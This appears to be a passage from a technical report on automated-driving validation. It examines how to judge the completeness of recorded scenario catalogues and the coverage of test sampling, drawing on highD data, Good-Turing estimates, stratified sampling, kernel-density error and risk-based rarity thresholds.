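Clustering can also make the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass too low, because the estimate depends on singletons, the categories recorded exactly once. Suppose 300 rare categories each appear six times, all in a single drive. None is a singleton, so they add nothing to the estimate. The developer should instead set aside one whole drive at a time and count the scenarios in it whose categories appear in no other drive. In this example, the total is 1,800 of 50,000 scenarios, which gives an estimated missing mass of 3.6%.

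De Gelder and colleagues treated every vehicle in highD as the ego vehicle once, so some of their scenarios describe the same event from different vehicles. This affects their coverage result too, because some of the 12 scenarios in the least-filled box could involve the same pair of vehicles, with each as the ego vehicle once.

### Six motorway sites and one T-junction

Scenarios from the same site also resemble each other, because the lanes, speed limit and nearby exits stay the same. The roughly 237,000 highD scenarios come from six sites, or nearly 40,000 per site. With so many per site, a correlation of only 0.001 between them would reduce the effective sample size to about 5,900. At that correlation, more filming at the same sites could never raise it above 6,000. For inD, which has four intersections, the limit would be 4,000.

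Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the sites as a random selection from the whole domain. The highD recordings all come from the area around Cologne, so no correction based on them can show how that area differs from the rest of Germany.

Ries recorded more than 100,000 driving sequences, but all at a single T-junction, so they can't be used to calculate how much sites differ. Ries expects sites to differ because some cities and districts have many more cyclists than others, and says that a safety claim about a particular area requires the frequencies for that area.

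### Recording in the flatlands

Hauer and colleagues warn that if their method shows that more data is needed, a developer who keeps recording in the flatlands is unlikely to find the scenarios that are common in the mountains.

The same problem can affect a developer who passes the test. Suppose nine tenths of the scenarios in an ODD occur in the flatlands and one tenth in the mountains. Ten categories, such as meeting a lorry in a hairpin bend, occur only in the mountains. Each makes up 5% of the scenarios there, or 0.5% of all scenarios in the ODD. The developer records 50,000 scenarios, all in the flatlands, and finds 45 categories with the frequencies in Hauer's motorway example. The dataset passes at 99% confidence, so the developer concludes that no category as common as one scenario in 10,000 is missing. But all ten mountain categories are missing. Each is fifty times as common as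 that, and together they make up 5% of the scenarios in the ODD.

The urn calculation uses a category's probability across the whole ODD, which is 0.005 for each mountain category. But the chance of missing a category depends on its probability where and when the developer records. For the mountain categories that probability is 0, so the developer will miss all ten however many flatland scenarios it records. With five million, it could claim a threshold a hundred times lower and would still have none of the ten.

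Good-Turing and the saturation curve would not help either, because the data contain no mountain scenarios. But a thousand recordings from the mountains would almost certainly include all ten categories, with about 50 examples of each.

Hauer and colleagues require "sufficiently diverse" data from different parts of the country where the system will drive. Their example of biased data is motorway recordings from a single straight stretch 10 km long. They add that most data-driven methods in the field assume diversity, usually without saying so. Much of the argument for completeness depends on this requirement, which the urn calculation cannot check. Someone has to know which differences matter. Maps show mountains but not local habits such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light changes to green.

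### A plan for a random sample of German traffic

The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) commissioned *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen* (Hosten, Tenbrock and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a sampling plan for recording traffic representatively on motorways, on rural roads and in built-up areas. The plan is meant to work with recordings from vehicles, roadside sensors or drones, and to give reliable estimates of how often each scenario occurs.

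The conditions that influence which scenarios occur include gradients, curves, traffic volume, jams, earlier accidents and weather. Hosten and colleagues divide the area and the study period into small elements, which could be one stretch of motorway during one hour, so that these conditions vary as little as possible within each element. They treat the occurrence of scenarios as a random process only within an element. In the urn model, each element therefore has its own urn, rather than one urn covering the whole country, and the developer must first choose urns at random.

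Hosten and colleagues worked out this random choice for motorways. Using data from the federal road information system, they built a continuous mathematical model of the network. A computer can pick random sites on it and estimate how sharply the road curves at each. As an example of dividing a domain into strata (groups with similar conditions), they sorted curve radii into classes and examined how often a random sample included each class. The result depended on how finely they divided the classes and on the number of sites. If a class of sharp bends makes up 2% of the network, for instance, 50 random sites have a 36% chance of including none of it. Reaching a 95% chance of including at least one such bend takes about 150 sites.

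The plan also accounts for events that the sensors record only in part. If a drone captures half of the lane changes in an element, each captured one counts as two. Hosten and colleagues tested this on highD by detecting lane changes from sideways speed, with several thresholds. A lower threshold makes the detected lane change longer, so the camera is more likely to cut it off. After weighting, the estimated frequencies were similar for all the thresholds, which they take as a sign that the method is plausible.

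They use the same capture probability to estimate the minimum number of elements to observe. If a rare scenario occurs in one element in 1,000 and the drone captures half of its occurrences, they would need to observe about 6,000 elements for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

Random site selection and weighting therefore appear feasible, at least for motorways and lane changes. But Hosten and colleagues tested the weighting on existing highD data, from sites their procedure had not selected, and did not carry out the survey. BASt's published summary works through only one set of strata, curve radii, and does not estimate the cost of a national survey.

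Hosten and colleagues conclude that any description of the driving task based on observed scenarios is "inevitably incomplete", because scenarios occur at random. They suggest adding knowledge from other sources, as the German research project PEGASUS did when it introduced logical scenarios. These give ranges of speeds and distances instead of single recorded values.

### The designed domain and the real one

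An ODD describes the conditions an automated driving system (ADS) is designed for. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) calls the real conditions that an ADS will have to handle the target operational domain (TOD).

Ries illustrates the difference with Waymo's early driverless taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix. The service operated only in sunny, dry weather, so its ODD excluded rain. But Phoenix has about 27 rainy days a year, so rain was part of the TOD.

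The standard is inconsistent about whether the TOD or the ODD is larger. It says that the TOD will often include more than the ODD, then that one can generally expect the ODD to include all of the TOD, and finally that either is possible. It is clearer that no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in the TOD. ISO therefore wants developers to define the boundary objectively and to give the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD.

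A developer who discards all recordings from outside the ODD will have little data on how vehicles leave it. For a system designed for dry roads, a recording of the first minutes of an unexpected shower may be more useful than another thousand hours of driving in dry weather.

The TOD also determines how likely each scenario category is to occur. Two cities can both fit the description "urban streets, dry, up to 50 km/h" and have very different numbers of cyclists. A developer who moves the vehicle to another city therefore needs a new urn, even if the ODD stays the same. De Gelder and colleagues leave the question of how to measure an ODD's coverage of a TOD to future research.

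### Traffic that changes during and after recording

De Gelder and colleagues describe traffic as changing rapidly, with more cycling, shared vehicles and growing automation. A city dataset recorded before rental e-scooters arrived contains none of them, however large it is.

The calculation is also less reliable if traffic changes during recording. Suppose a new kind of scenario emerges while a developer records 50,000 scenarios over two years, and its probability rises steadily from zero to one in 10,000. If it had been that common from the start, independent recordings would have had a 0.7% chance of missing it. Because its average probability was half that, the chance is 8%. By the end of the two years, its probability has reached the threshold and may still be rising.

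Using only recent recordings reduces this problem but leaves a smaller dataset. A short campaign can also miss regular variation. Ries's month of recordings at the T-junction, for example, could not include both summer and winter.

### What repairs would cost

The simplest way to handle correlation within drives is to count drives instead of scenarios, which doesn't require estimating the correlation. If 500 independent drives contain no unknown category, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any unknown category that appears in at least one drive in 167. The resulting claim is weaker because a long drive counts no more than a short one. Drives on the same route in the same week may still resemble each other, in which case the developer should count routes or weeks instead.

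Counting sites gives a much weaker result. Even if the six highD sites had been chosen at random, they could rule out only unseen categories that would appear in the recordings at 39% or more of motorway sites. For inD's four intersections, the figure would be 53%.

Stratified sampling deals with the flatlands problem. The developer divides the domain by features such as region, road type and weather, and records in every stratum. If the rarity threshold applies to the domain as a whole, this need not take more recordings, though it takes more travel. But a developer who wants to exclude categories as common as one in 10,000 within each stratum needs about 30,000 independent scenarios from each. Four regions, three road types, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 72 strata, which require over two million scenarios. The developer also has to choose the strata, so the recordings can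 still miss a difference that nobody thought of.

Weighting is cheaper because it uses existing recordings. *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data* (Hiller, 2024) compares recorded drives with OpenStreetMap and German weather service data, which can also be matched to traffic volumes or accident records. The comparison shows which conditions are too common or too rare in the recordings, and Hiller's method can then calculate how many additional kilometres would balance the dataset.

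Weighting the recordings can correct the estimated frequencies, and Roßberg and colleagues could have done this for their balanced highD sample, but it cannot reveal a missing category. Suppose 10% of traffic in the domain drives in rain, but only 1,000 of the 50,000 recorded scenarios are rainy. Counting each rainy scenario about five times gives rain its proper share. The developer still has only 1,000 rainy scenarios in which to find a category that occurs only in rain, and could miss one that makes up 0.2% of rainy traffic.

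The reference data also have to come from outside the dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement* seems to break this rule in one example, which compares an invented set of 1,600 test scenarios with an estimate of real traffic. The set deliberately overrepresents difficult conditions. Its published weights imply adverse weather in about 38% of scenarios, compared with 30% in the assumed traffic. On the distance measure used, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, that difference alone requires a distance of at least 0.08, but the published distance is 0.0023. The published values closely fit a calculation that treats the 1,600 scenarios themselves as the observations of real traffic, which would mean that the example mostly compared the set with itself. The paper acknowledges that both sides of such a comparison often come from the same limited data, and leaves this problem to future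 work.

To account for change over time after release, a developer could take one random scenario from each of 5,000 drives every three months and check whether each fits a fixed catalogue. Taking only one per drive removes the correlation within drives. If all 5,000 fit, the 95% upper limit on the missing mass for that period is 0.06%. The developer has to keep paying for recording and review, and learns about a new category only after vehicles have begun to encounter it.

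Large fleets send back plenty of data, but it is often not a random sample. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. It also describes a "data flywheel", in which developers identify a model's mistakes in use, correct the labels and retrain the model. Selecting mistakes is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes difficult scenarios look more common than they are and leaves out new ones that the model did not flag. For the urn calculation, the developer would need a separate random sample from the same fleet.

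## From a recorded category to a safe vehicle

A developer with a complete catalogue of scenario categories would know that cut-ins happen, but not how close the other vehicles come or whether the automated driving system will brake in time.

### How much one category varies

*Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (2022) points out that a developer needs realistic distributions of speeds, gaps and other values to calculate how probable different cut-ins are. One recorded cut-in supplies a single data point for those distributions.

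In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, published five years before TNO's coverage metrics, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to tell whether a developer has enough points. They compare looking for missing scenario categories to looking for undiscovered species, and recording the variety within a category to describing the variety within a species. Their own method deals with the activities from which they build scenarios, such as braking or changing lane, which correspond to the parts of an animal.

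Suppose d numbers describe each recorded braking, and $X_i$ is the set of numbers for the i-th of n brakings. Let f(x) be the true density, which is high for common combinations of values and low for rare ones. De Gelder and colleagues estimate it by placing a small bell-shaped bump, called a kernel, on each recorded point and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat f(x;n)=\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right)$$

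K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. Their measure of completeness is the expected error of this estimate:

$$\text{MISE}(n)=E\left[\int\left(f(x)-\hat f(x;n)\right)^2dx\right]$$

This measure is the squared difference between the true and estimated densities, summed over every combination of values and then averaged over all the datasets of size n that the developer might have collected. A low value means that the recordings give a good picture of how brakings vary.

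Nobody knows the true density, so de Gelder and colleagues replace this error with an approximation that needs only the recordings:

$$J(n)=\frac{h^4}{4}\int\left(\nabla^2\hat f(x;n)\right)^2dx+\frac{1}{(2\sqrt{\pi})^d\,n h^d}$$

The first term is the error from smoothing. Wide bumps flatten real peaks, most of all where the density has high curvature, as measured by $\nabla^2\hat f$. The second term is the error from chance, which arises when narrow bumps follow accidental clusters in the data. More recordings reduce the second term directly and allow narrower bumps, which reduce the first.

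De Gelder and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with two independent parameters with known densities. They repeated the estimate 200 times for samples of various sizes. J followed the real error closely but was always somewhat higher, so a developer who relies on it will tend to record more data than necessary.

They then used 60 hours of ordinary driving by 20 people, which contained about 2,800 brakings. They described each braking with three numbers: the average deceleration, the total change in speed and the final speed. They left out brakings that ended in a full stop, because a large peak at a final speed of zero would have distorted the approximation.

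The result depended on how the three numbers were assumed to relate. Treating all three as dependent gave a J of about 0.0046 for the whole dataset. Average deceleration was only weakly correlated with the other two, and treating it as independent of them lowered J to about 0.0022. If the developer's threshold is 0.003, about 800 brakings are enough when average deceleration is treated as independent. When all three are treated as dependent, de Gelder and colleagues extrapolate that it would take about 28,000 brakings, or 600 hours of driving.

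The extrapolation is rough. In theory, with three parameters and the best possible bandwidth, halving the error takes 3.4 times as much data, but on the curve they fitted to the brakings it takes 47 times as much. If the error fell at the theoretical rate from 2,800 brakings onwards, about 6,000 brakings would be enough to reach the threshold. They report that outliers distorted some of the bandwidths, which may explain part of the difference.

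J never reaches zero with a finite dataset, so it has no equivalent of 100%. The developer has to choose a threshold, and de Gelder and colleagues suggest two from experience, for data scaled to a standard deviation of one. At 0.01, the estimate is reliable enough to study normal driving, and at about 0.001 it also describes the edge cases accurately. Extending their fitted curves to 0.001 gives about 54,000 brakings with the independence assumption and about 13 million without it, or 1,200 and 270,000 hours of driving at the rate in their data. These extrapolations go too far to be used for planning a recording campaign, but the gap shows how strongly the result depends on the independence assumption. In their 2024 work on coverage, the TNO researchers required a measure that is a percentage and can reach 100%, and J meets neither requirement.

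J can also be low when the dataset lacks cases that matter for safety. Suppose 1% of brakings are hard and form their own cluster, half as wide in each parameter as the data as a whole, and the dataset contains none of them. Leaving them out adds only about 0.00002 to the error, a fiftieth of the stricter threshold, because squaring makes small densities almost zero. In the published charts, average decelerations run up to about 3 m/s², which is gentle compared with an emergency stop. Safety testers are probably among the users who, as De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge, may care more about which values are possible than about how likely each one is.

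Whole scenarios are harder than single activities because they have more parameters. In theory, halving the error with twelve parameters takes 16 times as much data. The highD recordings contain 2,992 cut-ins, about as many as the brakings in this study, but a cut-in involves the speeds of at least two cars, the gap between them and the path of the car that changes lane. De Gelder and colleagues expect that applying their method to whole scenarios might be impractical and leave this to future work. There is also no agreement on which parameters to use. *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* finds "no common ground" on how to define a scenario so that its tests support valid conclusions.

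### Gaps between the test cases

Even with a perfect density, the developer could simulate only some of the infinitely many possible cut-ins. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a complete set of categories reduces the testing effort only if the developer can justify leaving some categories out.

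Testers therefore pick a limited number of values for each parameter and assume that the ADS behaves similarly in between. If it copes with gaps of 10 m and 12 m, they expect it to cope with 11 m. Neurohr and colleagues doubt this for systems that use machine learning to recognise objects, because a tiny change in the input can make such a system misclassify an object. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the assumption does not hold in general, and a survey that found no method of guaranteeing that it does.

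Choosing values according to how common they are makes the tests more realistic. But it discards unlikely combinations, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that some of those could be critical. So even a developer with a good estimate of the density has a reason to depart from it when choosing tests.

### Why a good test can stop being one

Pretschner and colleagues argue that a developer who replays the recorded drives to avoid these choices cannot justify this as better than random testing.

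They begin their argument by defining a good test case as one that looks for a potential fault at reasonable cost. The fault only has to be potential, because otherwise a faultless system could have no good tests. Experience shows that software tends to fail at the limits of a range, which gives a tester a reason to try the smallest possible gap, but a recorded drive comes with no such reason for using it as a test.

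A recording may happen to expose a fault in one version of the system and reveal little about the next, as in the earlier lane-change example, where the more cautious version stayed in its lane. Pretschner and colleagues argue that although the recording still tests whether the system stays in its lane when the gap is too small, countless other scenes would test the same thing, and nothing distinguishes this one. They compare reusing the recording to assuming that a good test for a VW Beetle must be a good test for a Ferrari. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, use a counterexample to show that reusing old cases in this way can leave faults hidden.

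The argument applies only when a change affects the function under test. If engineers have changed the parking software, replaying old lane changes is a sensible check that they haven't broken anything else. Pretschner and colleagues accept such regression tests.

For a changed function, they would have the simulator search for new cases. It starts from a category, varies the speeds and gaps, and keeps the variations that bring the ADS closer to another vehicle. If the distance falls below the safety margin, the search has found a fault. Otherwise, the last test is still useful because it came as close to a violation as the search could get.

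Searching the parameter range is a better use of a catalogue than replay, but Pretschner and colleagues concede that the search can stop at a near miss when a collision exists elsewhere in the range. Neurohr and colleagues add that it can find only dangers that depend on the chosen parameters and that the simulator computes correctly. For example, if road wetness is not a parameter of the cut-in, the search will not find a skid caused by a wet road.

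Another option is to record the ADS itself. *Post-hoc scenario-based testing of automated driving systems* (2025) describes operating the system in its real environment, finding the scenarios in the recordings afterwards and checking whether the system met its requirements in each. In a trial with a controller for platooning, in which vehicles follow each other closely under automatic control, the method exposed an unknown bug. The objection to replay does not apply, because every recording shows what this system did. But the developer has to wait for scenarios to occur, and has to drive again after any change that affects those scenarios.

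### Failures per randomly drawn scenario

Random tests are a poor way to look for a particular fault, but they are a direct way to estimate how often a system will fail. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, who are not the team behind TrafficNet, put this at the centre of their account. They define the probability of failure per scenario, θ, as the chance that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from the traffic it will meet. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event that the assessor cares about. With categories, it becomes

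$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\theta_i$$

where $p_i$ is the occurrence probability of category i and $\theta_i$ is the chance that the ADS fails in a random scenario of that category. The urn model provides estimates of the $p_i$, but no amount of recorded human driving provides the $\theta_i$.

A coverage percentage measures how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests have reached. It doesn't weight each part of the ODD by how common it is or how often the system fails there, so Zhao and colleagues say that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

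An invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose three categories make up 90%, 9% and 1% of traffic, and the ADS passes all 1,000 tests drawn at random from each category. Coverage is 100%. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with as many as one failure in every 370 scenarios, if all the failures occur in the most common category. At the density of scenarios in highD, that is one failure about every 60 km. If the developer had drawn the same number of tests, 3,000, at random from traffic as a whole and the ADS had passed them all, the upper limit would have been one failure in every 1,000 scenarios.

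If the catalogue is incomplete, the sum has further terms for the missing categories. Scenario-based testing does not test those categories, so a perfect test record is no evidence about how the vehicle handles them. On the road, the vehicle meets them in proportion to how common they are. This is the main reason completeness matters for a claim about risk, even though completeness cannot establish such a claim.

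### Neither way of testing always wins

Zhao and colleagues also ask which kind of testing leads to a safer vehicle after engineers fix the faults it reveals. They treat distance-based testing as random draws from traffic, and scenario-based testing as a fixed number of draws from each category. In their simplest model, the system has one fault, and engineers remove it completely the first time it causes a failure.

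If a system fails with probability q per random scenario, the expected failure probability after t random tests is $q(1-q)^t$, since the fault survives only if all t tests miss it. For scenario-based testing it is

$$q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

where n is the number of categories, $t_i$ is the number of tests in category i, and $d_i$ is the chance that one of them exposes the fault.

Suppose, for example, that the ADS fails in one of every 1,000 scenarios in only one of the ten categories that TNO counted in highD, and that the developer can run 10,000 tests. The developer can draw the tests at random from traffic or divide them equally, with 1,000 per category. The failure rate is invented, but the categories' shares of traffic come from the highD counts.

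| | Fault in cut-ins | Fault in following a cruising vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios | 1.3% | 43% |
| Failure probability before testing | 0.000013 | 0.00043 |
| Chance that random tests find the fault | 12% | 99% |
| Chance that equal tests per category find it | 63% | 63% |
| Expected failure probability after random tests | 0.000011 | 0.000006 |
| Expected failure probability after equal tests | 0.000005 | 0.00016 |

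The equal division is better for the rare category and much worse for the common one. Zhao and colleagues show that it is better for any category whose share is below 1/n, here one in ten. For a fault that can occur in any category, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians, scenario-based testing is better only if its tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary traffic does. Choosing difficult cases should achieve that if the tester is right about which cases are difficult for the system.

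The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing one that appears every five years. They still matter in a large fleet, because each would cause a failure about twice a year among ten thousand robotaxis operating around the clock.

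The model assumes that a fix works and introduces no new fault, but Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that this assumption can fail. The model also assumes an equal budget for both methods. In practice, a simulator can run far more tests than a test fleet can drive, which strongly favours scenario-based testing if the simulator is accurate.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator by comparing its failure rate with the real one. In their invented example, 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The first simulator reaches only 83% confidence, and an improved version passes. The check works because near misses are common in the example. For serious accidents, 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that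 never produced an accident would look accurate. Zhao and colleagues say that one would then also need other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

### Turning kilometres into scenarios

Another way to set the number of tests is to start from the distance needed for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, calculate how many scenarios correspond to that distance, then estimate how many a developer could simulate. The required number was still about ten times the feasible number. They thought other ways of reducing the effort could close the gap, but the field also lacked representative scenario catalogues and adequate simulation models of sensors, in their view.

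Betschinske and colleagues describe such a conversion, which uses the average distance driven in a scenario and cautious assumptions about how much scenarios overlap and how often driving conditions repeat. A cruder method is to multiply the distance by the number of scenarios per kilometre. At six scenarios per kilometre, as in highD, the 6.61 billion km for German motorways contain about 40 billion scenarios.

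Either way, the developer learns how many scenarios to run but not which ones, as Betschinske and colleagues point out. Forty billion simulated scenarios are equivalent to 6.61 billion km only if their proportions match those in traffic, or if the developer corrects for the difference. If the simulated set omits a category, none of the forty billion scenarios tests it, so the conversion depends on the completeness claim it was supposed to make unnecessary.

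### Setting the rarity threshold from a risk target

Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule for stopping tests should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. Assessors can choose the rarity threshold, p_new, in the same way, although neither Hauer's team nor Roßberg's derives it from a level of risk.

Suppose a single category is missing. It does harm at a rate equal to the number of scenarios per hour, times the category's occurrence probability, times the chance that one such scenario ends in serious harm. Setting this equal to the acceptable rate gives

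$$p_{new}=\frac{T}{s\,c}$$

where T is the acceptable rate of serious harm per hour, s is the number of scenarios per hour, and c is the chance of serious harm in one scenario of the unseen category.

All three inputs below are illustrative. Let the target be one serious harm in ten million hours, the same figure as the EU's indicative limit for deaths. Let there be 100 scenarios an hour, and let c be 1%. Then

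$$p_{new}=\frac{0.0000001}{100\times 0.01}=0.0000001$$

or one scenario in ten million. By the 3/p_new rule, ruling out such a category at 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent scenarios, which is 300,000 hours of recording.

The thresholds in the urn papers are far too high to meet the target. A category at 0.0001, the value in Hauer's motorway example, would occur once every 100 hours and cause serious harm once every 10,000 hours, which is a thousand times the target rate. At 0.00001, the lowest threshold that either team tried, the rate of serious harm would still be a hundred times the target.

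The choice of 100 scenarios an hour affects the number of scenarios but not the hours. Dividing the 3/p_new scenarios by s gives

$$\text{hours}=\frac{3}{s\,p_{new}}=\frac{3c}{T}$$

and s has disappeared. If software divides the same drives into 600 scenarios an hour, p_new has to be six times lower, the developer needs six times as many scenarios, and the recording still takes 300,000 hours. At this point, the urn calculation has become a distance calculation.

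It is the one in ISO 21448. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example for emergency braking requires a test distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A_H$ without a hazardous event, where $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and 1 − α is the confidence. At 95% confidence, $-\ln(\alpha)$ is the familiar 3. The standard also allows a developer to tolerate more hazardous events than harms, because most such events hurt nobody. The tolerable rate of hazardous events is the acceptable rate of harm divided by the product of three probabilities: that somebody is exposed to the danger, that nobody can then avert it, and that the result is severe.

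A developer could build up c in the same way. Suppose the ADS mishandles one in five scenarios of an unseen kind, half of those cases put another road user in danger, half of these end in a collision, and one collision in five is serious. The product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. But all four fractions are guesses about a kind of event that nobody has recorded, and the result is proportional to each of them.

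| Chance of serious harm in an unseen scenario (c) | p_new | Scenarios needed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000000001 | 3 billion | 30 million |
| 10% | 0.00000001 | 300 million | 3 million |
| 1% | 0.0000001 | 30 million | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 3 million | 30,000 |

The first row gives the hours needed to demonstrate the target directly, by driving the ADS without any serious harm. Looking for unseen categories instead reduces the hours by a factor of 100 when c is 1%, and that saving comes entirely from the assumed value of c.

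Recording has another advantage, which may matter more. Ordinary cars with sensors can do it, so nobody has to test an unproven ADS in traffic, and the results remain useful for the next version of the software. A thousand cars each recording two hours a day would collect 300,000 hours in five months. At 100 km/h, that is 30 million km, slightly less than Mercedes-Benz drove before releasing one generation of its E-Class. So the hope of avoiding distance-based testing is partly justified. A large manufacturer could record this much, but a small one would probably have to share data.

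The 300,000 hours are a minimum. The figure assumes independent scenarios, and the correlation within drives from the earlier example (a design effect of about six) would raise it to 1.8 million. The calculation also allows one missing category to use up the entire risk target, which leaves nothing for failures in known categories. If the developer reserves half the target for those failures, the required hours double. There could also be several missing categories, whose combined risk would have to stay within the target. The stricter test with a catalogue fixed in advance covers this case because it limits the total missing mass, but it requires all 30 million scenarios to fit the catalogue.

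Someone also has to notice the new category in the recordings. A category at the threshold would appear about three times in 30 million scenarios. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 300,000 ordinary scenes along with those three, and people would have to review them all.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed methods for shortening road tests and concluded that none can fully replace them. For scenario-based testing, they found no published value for how much coverage is enough. They see more promise in methods that study what precedes a failure. One is extreme value analysis, which estimates collision frequency from how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe. In earlier studies they cite, its estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving, although the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness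 to a collision. The method would help with an unseen category only if milder versions of the same danger appear in the data.

The developer can also lower c, the chance of serious harm in an unfamiliar scenario, instead of p_new. If a cautious fallback, such as slowing down and stopping when the scene makes no sense, cuts c from 1% to 0.1%, it shortens the recording as much as a tenfold increase in the data-collection fleet. A developer could estimate the effect by keeping some known categories out of development and testing the ADS on them in simulation. The estimate would probably be too favourable, because recorded categories are likely to be less strange than unrecorded ones.
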